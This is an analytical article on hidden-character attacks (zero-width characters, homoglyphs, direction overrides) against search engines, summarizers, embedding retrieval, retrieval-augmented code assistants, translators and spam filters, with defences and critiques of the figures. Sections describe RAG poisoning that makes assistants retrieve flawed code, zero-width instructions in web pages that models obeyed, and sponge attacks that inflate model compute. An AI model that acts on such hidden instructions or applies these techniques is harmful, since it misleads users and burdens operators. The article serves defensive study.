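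Invisible characters hid every altered page from Bing's normal search but changed only about a quarter of its chatbot's sources. This may be because the chatbot recognized the title and wrote its own search query without the invisible characters. A chatbot that does this would protect someone who pastes in an altered drug name, as long as it can work out the normal spelling.

The chatbot tests show that an altered question can change the answer and its sources. They did not include an equivalent of surfacing, so they do not show that an attacker can make a chatbot cite a prepared page.

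### Summaries and plagiarism checks

A search service may also summarize the pages it finds. A web page's author usually doesn't know which program will do this, so Boucher and colleagues tested whether changes made for one summarizer also work on others. They altered every character in 500 news articles. Then they removed some of the changes at random, as long as the summary from Facebook's BART model stayed very different from the original summary, with a BLEU score of no more than 0.1 between the two.

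The altered articles produced an average BLEU score of about 0.1 on BART, as intended, and less than 0.2 on two smaller summarizers. Invisible characters, homoglyphs and deletions all worked. The researchers left out reorderings because they could not reliably remove the direction controls from the summaries before scoring. Unlike a BERT model, BART does not drop zero-width characters, because it uses a byte-level vocabulary like RoBERTa's.

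These scores probably exaggerate the harm, because two good summaries of the same article may include different facts and so share few words. In one example, the normal summary said that the director of *Wonder Woman* was leaving the film. The summary of the altered article said that the director and the studio "have decided not to move forward with the movie". The BLEU score was only 0.01, although the second summary still included the main event. But a reader could easily conclude from it that the studio had cancelled the film.

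A plagiarism checker is a search engine that takes a submitted text as its query and looks for matching passages elsewhere, so a hidden change that breaks the match can conceal copying. The researchers altered 50 quotations with the maximum number of changes and pasted them into the plagiarism checker of Grammarly, a popular writing tool. They tried all the classes of change except deletions, which the browser carried out before Grammarly received the text. Grammarly did not flag any of the altered quotations as plagiarism.

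With 50 quotations, the true detection rate for each type of change could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers do not report how many of the unaltered quotations Grammarly recognized. If it missed some of those too, the hidden changes did not cause all of the misses.

### Search by embeddings

An inverted index misses a page about *puppies* when someone searches for *young dogs*. To avoid this, many newer systems use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, here a single list of numbers that represents the whole text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The system then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

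A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists **a** and **b**, it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |**a**| is the length of **a** as an arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a query has the embedding (3, 4) and a relevant page has (4, 3). Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If hidden characters move the page's embedding to (5, 0), the similarity falls to 15/25 = 0.6, and a less relevant page with a score of 0.8 overtakes it.

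Unlike search with an inverted index, embedding search can still find a match after a hidden change. Whether it does depends on how far the change moves the embedding and how close the competing documents are. *BullyRAG*, by Huang, Yang and Chen, compares the similarity scores of five embedding models before and after an attack with zero-width spaces. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Embedding model | Before | After |
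|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GTR-T5-base | 74.4 | 42.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 72.7 | 20.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 59.0 | 22.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 60.6 | 53.3 |

GTE-Small's score did not change. Huang and colleagues explain that some tokenizers ignore these characters, and GTE-Small is based on BERT, whose cleaning step deletes them. The other four scores fell, but by very different amounts. A lower score matters only if other documents then rank higher, so we can't tell from the table how often each model would have failed to find the document.

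The cleaning step does not protect a BERT-based system against homoglyphs. *Fact-Saboteurs* tested a fact-checking program that uses BERT to pick the five sentences most relevant to a claim. The attack replaced letters in the top-ranked sentences with homoglyphs, choosing the changes that most reduced the relevance score. When the attack was limited to five changes, the program retrieved only 31.5% of the altered sentences, and its accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0% to 62.3%. Because the program no longer had the evidence, most of the changed verdicts were "not enough info", and it rarely labelled a true claim false.

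The attack worked only when the altered sentences replaced the originals. If a normal copy stays online, the program can find that copy instead. An attacker can therefore hide a page they control, but not a fact that other websites also report.

### Misspellings are a poor guide

Newer embedding models handle visible misspellings well. In *When Claims Evolve* (2025), typing errors lowered the retrieval score of a small model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, by 8 to 14 points, but lowered that of a much larger one, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, by no more than about 2 points. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with the idea that training on large amounts of messy web text helps models handle misspellings, but cautions that the pattern does not prove it.

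This robustness does not seem to extend to invisible characters. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model whose score fell the most in the test with zero-width spaces. The two experiments used different texts, different scores and very different amounts of data, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, it is probably because training text contains many misspellings but few hidden characters, as with translation.

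### Systems that fetch documents for a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. An attacker who controls what the search returns can influence the answer without changing the model.

Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, tested this on systems that help programmers write code. The attacker wants the system to retrieve code with a security flaw, and can add invisible characters to that code in a public repository, to the user's query, or to both. To alter the query, the attacker could run a website that offers to improve people's prompts, since users would copy the result without seeing the invisible characters.

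When altering only the code or only the query, the researchers used differential evolution, the same search method as in the translation attacks. Write *s* for the similarity of two embeddings, *q*′ for the altered query, *t* for the flawed code and *r* for the code that the system would normally retrieve. For an altered query, the search maximizes

*s*(*q*′, *t*) − *s*(*q*′, *r*),

so it moves the query towards the flawed code and away from the right answer. In one example, the flawed code reached the top three results after the researchers added invisible characters equal to half the length of the query.

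An attacker who can alter both texts doesn't need to search for changes that work. Adding the same invisible character throughout the query and the code makes their embeddings similar, because the hidden characters outweigh much of the meaning. The copied drug name has a similar effect in an inverted index, but there the altered texts match because they contain an identical string.

In the best results across several datasets and methods, the system retrieved the flawed code every time, and the language model used it in its answer in 99.44% of cases. The researchers set no limit on the number of changes for the sake of stealth, and their attack requires an embedding model that keeps invisible characters. When only one of the texts can be altered, the attacker also needs to query the same embedding model many times, which is easy if the model is public.

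Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, show that zero-width text can pass from a web page through retrieval to a language model. They built a collection of 6,200 pages, some of which contained hidden instructions, and tested BM25 and embedding-based retrieval. When the pages were not cleaned, the models followed instructions carried by zero-width text in 23.2% of queries, even though they were prompted not to obey anything in the retrieved pages. Normalization reduced this to 7.8%.

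That rate is much higher than the 1.1% maximum in Graves's trivia test for models without tools or hints. However, Guo and Wei used open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are weaker than the models in the trivia test. Their results on search rankings combine zero-width text with other tricks, such as text placed outside the visible part of the page, so they do not show how much zero-width characters alone affected retrieval.

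*Out of Sight* (2026) proposes that website owners use invisible characters to protect their pages from AI agents that collect web pages and compress them before use. The method tests different hidden changes and favours those that make the compressing model's predictions of what comes next less certain and fluent output less likely. Human visitors would see the normal page, but the site could become harder to find because a search engine may read the same altered text.

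## Can invisible changes slow a model down?

In a 2021 test on an open Facebook translation model, invisible changes at least doubled the running time, and reorderings seem to have raised it about twelvefold. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the test on a commercial service or a large language model. On a modern server, one slow request does less harm to other users than you might expect from these figures, unless the server runs out of memory.

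### Why inputs of equal length can cost different amounts

Researchers call an input made to raise the time or energy a model spends on it a sponge example. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, explain the idea with the steps of a typical translation program:

1. The tokenizer cuts the input into tokens.
2. The model turns each token into an embedding.
3. The model uses the input and the output so far to compute the next output token.
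4. The program adds that token to the output and repeats step 3 until the model produces a marker that ends the sentence.
5. The program joins the output tokens into readable text.

Most of the cost comes from the loop in steps 3 and 4. It grows roughly in proportion to

*I* × *E* × *O* × *D*,

where *I* and *O* are the numbers of input and output tokens, and *E* and *D* are the sizes of the input and output embeddings. The researchers list all four as quantities an attacker could manipulate. In an ordinary model the developer has already fixed the embedding sizes, so in practice an attacker can change only the two token counts. Suppose a sentence has 10 input tokens and a translation of 12. The product of the two counts is 120. If an altered version has 30 input tokens and makes the model produce 120, the product is 3,600, or thirty times as much.

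The formula measures the amount of computation, which isn't always proportional to running time. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow models down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that moving data in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

A text's character count is a poor guide to its token count. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of *Athazagoraphobia*, the fear of being forgotten, which has 16 characters.

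| Input, 16 characters each | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | ath, az, agor, aphobia | 4 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | ath, az, agor, aph, p, bi, a | 7 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | every character separately | 16 |

One typing error nearly doubles the count, and the slashes quadruple it. An unfamiliar input can also make the model take a long time to produce the end marker, which raises the second count.

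Sponge examples can also exploit activation sparsity. Many of the values inside a neural network are zero, and some specialized chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy on these chips. In the researchers' simulations, this raised the energy use of image models by only 1–3%. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip such zeros, according to Gu and colleagues, so for text the number of tokens matters far more.

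### The first sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. The first has white-box access to the model. The second has only black-box access but can measure the time or energy each input takes. The third can't measure anything on the target and has to reuse examples made for another model.

For text, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random texts and measures how long the model takes to process each one. It keeps the slowest tenth, makes new texts by joining the left part of one to the right part of another, changes some words at random and measures again. The resulting texts don't have to make sense, and a reader would see at once that they aren't normal sentences.

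They ran the examples on an Intel processor, a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card and a simulator of a specialized chip. The table shows the running time on the graphics card as a multiple of the time for normal text of the same length. The attacker here knows the model's internals.

| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
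| Textual entailment | 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 10.2 | 20.6 |
| English to French (2014 model) | 15 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2016 model) | 15 | 1.5 | 24.2 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.2 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian (2019 model) | 15 | 2.5 | 22.9 |

According to the abstract, running time and energy use both frequently increase thirtyfold. That figure is about right for the energy used by the German and Russian models, a little high for their running time, and far too high for the French model. Two of the three classification tasks barely slowed down, probably because a classifier gives one answer and stops. A toxicity filter is therefore a less promising target for slowdown attacks than a translator.

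In the chip simulator, the sponge examples for all three German and Russian models used almost the same energy, within 4% of each other, even though the models differ. This would happen if all three kept generating until they reached the same limit on output length. This explanation is not in the paper, but if it is correct, the factor of about 25 depends on where the developers had set the limit, and a lower limit would have made the factor smaller.

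Examples made for one English-to-German model also slowed three other translators, but only by factors of 1.6 to 3.3 on the graphics card, so an attacker who can't measure the target loses most of the effect.

All these factors are rough. For the 2016 German model, a second table in the paper gives a slowdown of 43 times instead of 24, mainly because the normal text took about 40% less time in that measurement. Running time and energy use also sometimes differed by a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations.

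### Six seconds on Azure

In the most quoted result, the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. A web copy of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues gives 111 milliseconds and 666 seconds in its abstract, but those figures are an error from converting the paper to a web page, which also turned 1.15 into "1.151.151.15". The introduction of the same copy gives the correct figures, as does the PDF throughout. The researchers' conference slides repeat the 1-millisecond baseline, and the charts of the experiment end at 9 seconds.

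The researchers knew nothing about the system behind the service. They kept every input to 50 characters, used a pool of 500 texts and ran the search for 50 rounds, or 25,000 requests. They did this four times, and every run found inputs that took seconds to translate. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. Azure gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9, so the scores would not have revealed the problem.

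The six-second delay is well supported, because both the researchers' server and Azure itself recorded delays of this size. The factor of 6,000 is more doubtful, because it depends on a baseline of only 1 millisecond. On the researchers' own graphics card, normal short inputs took at least 50 milliseconds. Azure's hardware was probably faster, but a fresh translation in 1 millisecond would be remarkable. The researchers suspected that Azure stored earlier translations and returned them almost instantly when it received the same text again. If some of the normal translations came from this store, the baseline is too low. With a baseline of 50 milliseconds, six seconds would be a slowdown of 120 times. Gu and colleagues warn about very small baselines in general and advise researchers to report them explicitly, because a large ratio may be mostly due to the small baseline.

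Shumailov and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft, and the two groups together added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American research organization, runs the catalogue.

### The invisible version

The sponge examples for Azure could be any string of characters. Boucher and colleagues tested whether an attacker could slow a model down without changing the visible sentence. They used the Fairseq English-to-French model and the search method from their translation experiment, but scored each attempt by the model's running time. They made examples from 500 sentences in each of the four classes, with budgets from zero to five. Each example took an average of 420 seconds to make.

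All four classes slowed the model, larger budgets slowed it more, and reorderings had the strongest effect. The researchers report a slowdown of "at least a factor of two", but quoting that minimum alone understates the result. Their chart of average running times has a scale marked up to 12, which suggests a much larger effect at the top end. Since reorderings were the strongest class, they probably reached about twelve times the normal running time with five changes.

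Boucher and colleagues write that their slowdown is smaller than the one Shumailov and colleagues achieved by putting Chinese characters into Russian text. There are several likely reasons:

- A visible attack can replace the whole text, while an invisible one has to keep every displayed letter and may make only five changes.
- For the results in the table above, the visible attack used a pool of 1,000 texts and 1,000 rounds, or about a million attempts. The invisible one used about 350.
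- The visible attack started from very short inputs, which leave more room for growth. Suppose a model stops after 400 output tokens at the latest. If the normal translation has 8 tokens, an attack can lengthen it 50 times. If it has 40, the most an attack can achieve is 10 times.

The choice of language also matters. The visible attack slowed the English-to-French model by a factor of only 3.9, so the invisible attack appears to have slowed this model more. The comparison puts the visible attack at a disadvantage, because it was limited to 15 characters, whereas five reorderings add 50 characters to a full sentence. Still, it shows that the need to stay invisible doesn't fully explain the gap between the two experiments.

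The invisible attack could probably slow the model down more than the chart suggests. Boucher and colleagues also plotted the edit distance between the outputs and the correct translations, on a scale that runs to 350 characters for the slow examples and 600 for the earlier search for bad translations. The earlier search therefore seems to have found longer outputs than the search for slow inputs did. If long outputs make the model slow, the timing search missed some of the slowest inputs. Running times vary with the state of the hardware, so they are a poor guide for a search with so few attempts.

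Each example also has to use more of the operator's computing time than the attacker spent making it. If a sentence normally takes 0.2 seconds to translate and the altered version takes 2.4, each use adds 2.2 seconds. The attacker then has to send the example about 190 times to exceed the 420 seconds spent on the search. If the operator stores earlier translations, as Azure may have done, only the first request takes extra time. The attack is more worthwhile if random changes also slow the model down. Boucher and colleagues report that arbitrary invisible characters typically do, but they give no separate timings for them.

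### How much of the effect is just longer text?

Any model takes longer over a longer text, so a slowdown is not always a sign of a weakness. Gu and colleagues measure it with an amplification factor:

*A* = *M*(altered text) / median of *M*(normal texts),

where *M* is the time, energy or number of tokens. The normal texts have to be comparable to the altered one and run on the same model and hardware. If the altered text comes from a particular sentence, that sentence takes the place of the median. The survey speaks of real amplification only if an input causes much more internal work than a normal input of the same externally visible size. It excludes oversized inputs, which would be slow anyway.

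When text contains invisible characters, its "externally visible size" can mean the size of the displayed text, which the characters don't change, or the size of the stored text that a server receives, which they increase. The stored size is the relevant one for an operator who wants to know whether a size limit would stop the attack.

Homoglyphs get past a character limit most easily, because they replace characters one for one. They slow the model by splitting familiar words into more tokens or by causing it to produce a longer output.

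Invisible characters, deletions and reorderings lengthen the stored text. The next table shows how five changes affect a 120-character sentence. The last column shows how much longer a model would take to process normal text of the new length if running time grew in proportion to length.

| Class | Stored characters | Expected increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | 120 | none |
| Invisible character | 125 | 4% |
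| Deletion | 130 | 8% |
| Reordering | 170 | 42% |

If reorderings make the sentence take twelve times as long, it would still take about 8.5 times (12/1.42) as long as a normal sentence of 170 characters, assuming time grows in proportion to length. If time grew with the square of the length, the factor would be about 6. For invisible characters, a twofold slowdown would fall only to 1.9. Extra length therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the slowdown, but Boucher and colleagues did not time normal sentences of matching length, which would settle the question.

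The answer changes when an attacker adds invisible characters without a limit. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 of them. A 120-letter sentence with 1,000 invisible characters looks short but is oversized, so it may well be slow to process. However, an operator who counts stored characters can reject it as easily as any other long text.

Invisible characters can't slow down a model whose tokenizer discards them, as BERT's does. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested 16 kinds of character change and text padding on three other models and compared the growth in the number of tokens with the share of correct answers lost. The two rose together, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that both put the 16 conditions in the same order. One model lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, but only 2.6% with a right-to-left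 override, which left the tokens nearly unchanged. The experiment didn't measure running time, but it confirms that invisible characters can still greatly increase the number of tokens some models have to process.

### Attacks that lengthen the output

A large language model also produces one token at a time until it generates an end marker or reaches a limit. A short question can lead to a very long answer, so newer attacks mostly try to lengthen the output. Some use prompts that delay the end marker. Others target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. An attacker can also place such text in a document that a system retrieves, or tamper with the model's training data.

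The reader can see all of a prompt that merely looks harmless, so it isn't invisible in the sense used here. The closest invisible case involves images. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) describes small changes to a picture that are meant to make a model write at least 10,000 tokens about it. No pixel value changed by more than 4 out of 255, which is hard to see. The attack reached the token target in over 70% of cases, and average running time rose more than 200-fold on one model and about 400-fold on the others.

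No published experiment seems to have used invisible characters to slow down a current large language model. The effect may be weaker than in 2021, because newer models cope better with damaged text and are less likely to produce the repetition that made some Fairseq outputs long. But a reasoning model might still take longer to run, because it could generate many tokens while working out what a strange string means.

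Hiding the changes also does little for attackers who send the text themselves, since nobody at the service reads millions of requests. It helps when someone else submits the text unknowingly. A person might paste an altered paragraph into a translator, or an AI agent might read an altered web page. The request then comes from a legitimate customer, so blocking the attacker's account does not stop it.

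### When a slow request harms other users

Shumailov and colleagues ran one input at a time, so each slow input delayed every input after it. Large services instead process many requests together. In the simplest arrangement, a server starts a group of requests at once and accepts no more until the longest has finished, so one long answer delays all the other requests.

Current servers mostly avoid this with continuous batching. After each output token, the server checks whether any request has finished and gives its place to the next one in the queue. If an endless request occupies one of a server's 16 places, short requests can still run in the other 15.

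Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how much a strong attack that lengthens outputs slows a model down for normal users. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. When 50% to 75% of requests came from the attack, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answer and about 7% longer for each further token. The attack mainly slowed the attacker's own requests.

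They also derive a limit on the average delay that one attack request causes. It is at most

*T* / *B*,

where *T* is the time the server needs to read the attacker's input and *B* is the number of places. The length of the attacker's output doesn't appear in the formula. If reading the input takes 0.8 seconds and there are 16 places, other users wait at most 0.05 seconds longer on average, whether the attack produces a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

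The formula applies only when the server has spare capacity and free memory. A server with 16 places has spare capacity if it is less than about 94% busy. Long requests keep their places for longer, so enough of them can push a busy server over this limit. Memory can also run out, because a model stores data about every earlier token of each request while it writes, and all requests share the space. The server then has to make new requests wait or interrupt those already running. In tests that deliberately filled this memory, other users waited 75 to 742 times as long for their first token.

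Invisible characters could contribute to such a failure because every extra input or output token takes up memory, though Wang and colleagues did not test them. Their results suggest that an operator should monitor the total number of tokens in memory as well as how long each request takes.

Harm also depends on the slow model's role in a larger system. Gu and colleagues recommend looking at the model's share of the total response time and at how much delay the system can tolerate. Suppose a website takes 400 milliseconds to show a page, including 20 to translate a comment. If a hidden change makes the translation twelve times slower, the translation takes 240 milliseconds and the page takes 620. Visitors wait 1.55 times as long, which few would notice. If the same model translates live subtitles and has no time to spare, each slow sentence delays the next, and the subtitles fall further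 behind the speaker.

### Limits on tokens, time and spending

Many services limit how often a customer may send requests. Shumailov and colleagues point out that this is not enough against sponge examples, because an attacker can make each request take more computation without sending more requests. Operators also need to limit the computation each request can use.

A character limit does this badly. Suppose a service accepts up to 1,000 characters and runs a model with a byte-level tokenizer. Normal English has about four characters per token, so the operator expects at most 250 tokens. The table shows what could arrive instead.

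| Text | Displayed characters | Stored characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |
| Letters separated by slashes | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Letters separated by zero-width spaces | 500 | 1,000 | about 1,000 to 2,000 |

The third text is within the limit but may contain eight times as many tokens as expected, because a zero-width space can take up to three tokens. If the service counts only displayed characters, the limit doesn't work, because a text can also contain any number of invisible ones. With a limit of 400 tokens, the service would accept the first text and reject the other two. It has to run the tokenizer before it can count tokens, but this takes little computation compared with running the model.

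A token limit that suits English speakers may reject an ordinary message in Burmese, because tokenizers usually cut text in less common languages into more pieces than English text. An operator can set a separate limit for each language or a higher one for everybody, but the higher limit also lets attackers submit more tokens.

The output also needs a limit, and its effect depends on where the operator places it. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. For example, a server saves computation if it stops the model after 300 tokens, but not if it lets the model finish and then shortens the answer. Similarly, a limit on a reasoning model's final answer doesn't restrict the reasoning that comes before it.

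A translation system can limit output length fairly tightly, because a translation is rarely several times as long as the original. If Azure had stopped at four times the number of input characters, the 50-character inputs could have produced at most 200 characters instead of thousands. The operator should base this limit on the characters that remain after any cleaning, because a limit based on input tokens would rise with each token an attacker adds.

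A timeout covers causes of delay that token limits miss. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers measure the time or energy that normal inputs use before releasing a model, then set a cut-off. Any input that exceeds it gets an error message. If a normal translation takes 0.1 seconds, the slowest legitimate one takes 0.5 seconds and the cut-off is 0.6 seconds, no request can run for more than six times the normal time. Running times vary between machines and with load, so the cut-off needs some margin. A token count doesn't vary with either, so it makes a more predictable first limit.

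Timeouts and token limits protect the service but not the person whose text an attacker has altered. That person gets an error message or half a translation for a sentence that looks normal, and trying again doesn't help, so the attack has still made the service unavailable to them. An error message that mentions unusual hidden characters would at least tell them what to fix. Where a late answer is dangerous, as in a self-driving car, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing the system for the slowest case and giving it a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

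When a service charges by the token, the attacker pays the operator for the extra work. Wang and colleagues use example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At these prices, an answer of 10,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents, compared with 0.045 cents for one of 300, so occupying a large service would be expensive. A service that is free, or that charges by the character or by the request, bears the extra cost itself.

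However, whoever sends the request pays the charge, and with hidden text this may be the victim. If a shop uses a paid model to answer customers' emails and someone sends it an altered email, the shop, not the sender, pays for every extra token. The shop therefore needs its own limit on the tokens it will buy for each message, even if the company that runs the model loses nothing.

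## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Criminals have used hidden characters to get spam and phishing emails past filters, and a September 2026 study shows that invisible characters and homoglyphs also work in text messages. Evidence of real attacks on translators and search engines is much weaker.

### Four conditions

A hidden change matters in practice only if all of these hold:

- The special characters survive copying, posting and transmission.
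- They stay invisible on the victim's screen.
- The target does not remove them before it processes the text.
- The attacker gains more than from a cruder trick, such as a misspelling.

The table applies the first three to each class.

| Class | Copying | Text messages | On screen | If the target removes control characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | usually survives | arrived intact | usually invisible | the attack fails |
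| Homoglyph | survives | arrived intact | depends on the font | no effect on the attack |
| Reordering | survives if the selection includes the controls | failed | usually invisible | the letters stay in the wrong order |
| Deletion | usually fails | not tested | most browsers show traces | the extra letters stay |

The conditions an attack must meet depend on how the text reaches the system. Copying doesn't matter when the attacker submits the text directly, but the drug-name fraud depends on copying.

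The fourth condition is easiest to meet in phishing, where an email has to fool a filter and also look respectable to its reader.

### Hidden characters in text messages

Before testing any filters, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* whether hidden changes reach a real phone. They used both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. For each type of change, they sent ten messages over each system to a Samsung phone and ten to an iPhone. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and displayed normally on both phones. Reorderings failed before sending because the messaging app corrupted the direction control as the researchers composed the message.

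The test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may remove invisible characters from messages in transit. But bulk spammers usually send messages from programs rather than a phone's messaging app, so they might be able to send direction control characters that the researchers could not.

Salman and colleagues then tested three kinds of filter: three phone apps, three online services and a group of open models from Hugging Face. They sent messages to the apps from a new SIM card, so that no filter could rely on the sender's reputation. Phone networks also check who is sending messages and how many they send, and might stop some messages that the apps missed.

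The next table shows the percentage of spam messages that each app and open model caught. The cruder trick is to put a visible space inside a suspicious word.

| Filter | Unaltered | Visible space | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| maria_distilbert | 97.7 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 31.9 |
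| maria_roberta | 99.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| mrm8488_bert | 78.3 | 81.1 | 55.6 | 70.9 |
| ngadou_bert | 94.1 | 62.0 | 90.6 | 67.9 |
| satish860_sms | 96.4 | 51.0 | 88.3 | 36.0 |
| sureshs_distilbert | 92.9 | 58.4 | 80.6 | 27.6 |
| wesley_bert | 85.2 | 53.1 | 65.6 | 33.2 |

All three apps missed more than half of the spam with hidden changes, but adding a visible space worked nearly as well. Invisible characters lowered the apps' detection by only 5 to 9 points more than a space did, and homoglyphs by 6 to 14 points more. The space was more effective than invisible characters against five of the seven open models. Hidden characters can also cost the sender money, because a single one makes SMS switch to an encoding that fits 70 characters into a message instead of 160. A long scam may then need two or three messages instead of one.

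The comparison is rough, because the visible attack changed at most one character in each suspicious word and the paper reports no such limit for the hidden attacks. The comparison also measures only the filter's response, but a gap in the middle of a bank's name may put off the person the scammer wants to reach.

The one RoBERTa model lost far more accuracy to invisible characters than any BERT-type model, which fits the earlier explanation that BERT's tokenizer deletes them. But the BERT-type models lost some accuracy too, and wesley_bert lost almost 20 points. If these models used the standard cleaning step and the attack used only zero-width characters, their scores should not have changed. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy.

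Salman and colleagues write that every system they tested was vulnerable, but for the online services they give results only for unaltered messages. The services performed poorly even on these. SpamHunter caught 14.6% of spam and OOPSpam 31.3%. Plino caught 83.4% of spam but also flagged 65.0% of legitimate messages. None of the three was designed specifically for text messages.

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The altered messages reportedly came from a random sample of 300 spam messages in the main test set. But maria_roberta caught 99.7% of the sample before alteration and only 68.2% of the spam in the main test, a difference far too large to be due to chance. One reported score, 99.74%, is also impossible with 300 messages, though it matches 391 out of 392. The large drops are probably real, since they appear in nearly every filter, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

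### Training on altered spam

In adversarial training, developers add altered examples to a model's training data so that it learns to recognize them. Salman and colleagues tried this on their own small BERT model. They trained one version on all nine kinds of change in the study, six visible and three hidden. They trained another on only inserted letters and invisible characters, which shows how well the training carries over to kinds of change that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of altered spam caught.

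| Change | No altered examples | Two kinds in training | All nine kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
| Reorderings | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

The researchers conclude that training a model on some changes protects it against others in the same family, but not well against those in a different family. The model trained on two kinds of change came within 2.3 points of the fully trained model on all the visible changes it had not seen, but remained 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. The researchers think this is because homoglyphs replace letters with ones from other scripts.

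The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Before any adversarial training, the model already caught between 94% and 97% of spam with the visible changes left out of training, so there was little room for improvement. The largest improvement was on homoglyphs, where detection rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, about two thirds of the gain from full training, even though the training data contained no homoglyphs. The experiment does show that a filter trained this way would still miss about one in five spam messages with homoglyphs, and that training on examples of homoglyphs would let it catch nearly all of them.

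The results for full training may be inflated. The paper describes the altered training examples as coming from the test set in one passage and from the training set in another. If the first passage is right, the researchers trained the model on versions of some messages they later used to test it.

### Combining several filters

A change that fools one model may not fool another with a different tokenizer. Salman and colleagues therefore combined the BERT model trained on two kinds of change with a fastText model and an LSTM, and compared three voting rules for combining their predictions.

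| Flag a message if | Unaltered spam caught | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one model votes "spam" | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| more than half do | 99.2% | 78.9% | 48.6% |
| all of them do | 92.3% | 29.8% | 20.6% |

Under the one-vote rule, the combined models always catch at least as much spam as the best single model. On invisible characters, the other two models added nothing to BERT's 98.7% detection rate. On homoglyphs, they raised detection from 79.7% to 88.6%, which is useful but still below the 99.5% of a single model trained on homoglyphs. Combining models therefore mainly helps against changes missing from the training data.

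False alarms add up under the same rule. The group of three wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.8% for the fully trained BERT model alone. A group of seven of the researchers' own models flagged 11.4%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are spam:

| Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on all nine kinds | 493 | 78 |
| Three models, one vote enough | 497 | 279 |
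| Seven models, one vote enough | 499 | 1,079 |

With seven models, more than two thirds of the flagged messages would be legitimate. For bank alerts and login codes, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, the researchers recommend flagging a message only if a majority or all of the models vote to. They do not report false-alarm rates for either rule, and in their tests the majority rule missed more than half of the homoglyph spam. Scammers often imitate banks, so following this advice weakens protection where it is badly needed.

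### What spammers have done

In 2014, Brian Bebeau of the security company Trustwave found a phishing email that used direction overrides to disguise its text, as reported in Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014). According to the article, spam filters by then checked far more than an email's content, so disguising the words did not guarantee delivery.

The sextortion emails of 2018, which threatened to expose victims' private lives unless they paid, used many invisible characters. LevelBlue, a security company, found zero-width non-joiners scattered through the words of one such message. The email looked normal in the mail program Thunderbird, but when the analysts highlighted the text, they saw random ordinary characters that the senders had also inserted. Spammers combine tricks, so it's hard to say how much the zero-width characters contributed.

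The best-documented case is Z-WASP, a phishing technique that researchers at the email-security company Avanan discovered in November 2018. The attackers put zero-width characters into the middle of malicious links. According to Check Point, which now owns Avanan, Microsoft's email software no longer recognized these as links, so it did not check the website's reputation or apply Safe Links, a feature that checks links for danger. Recipients saw nothing odd. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as noticing "a large number of hackers" using the method, which also worked against customers who paid for Microsoft's advanced protection. The first wave came on November 10, and Microsoft fixed the problem by January 9, 2019.

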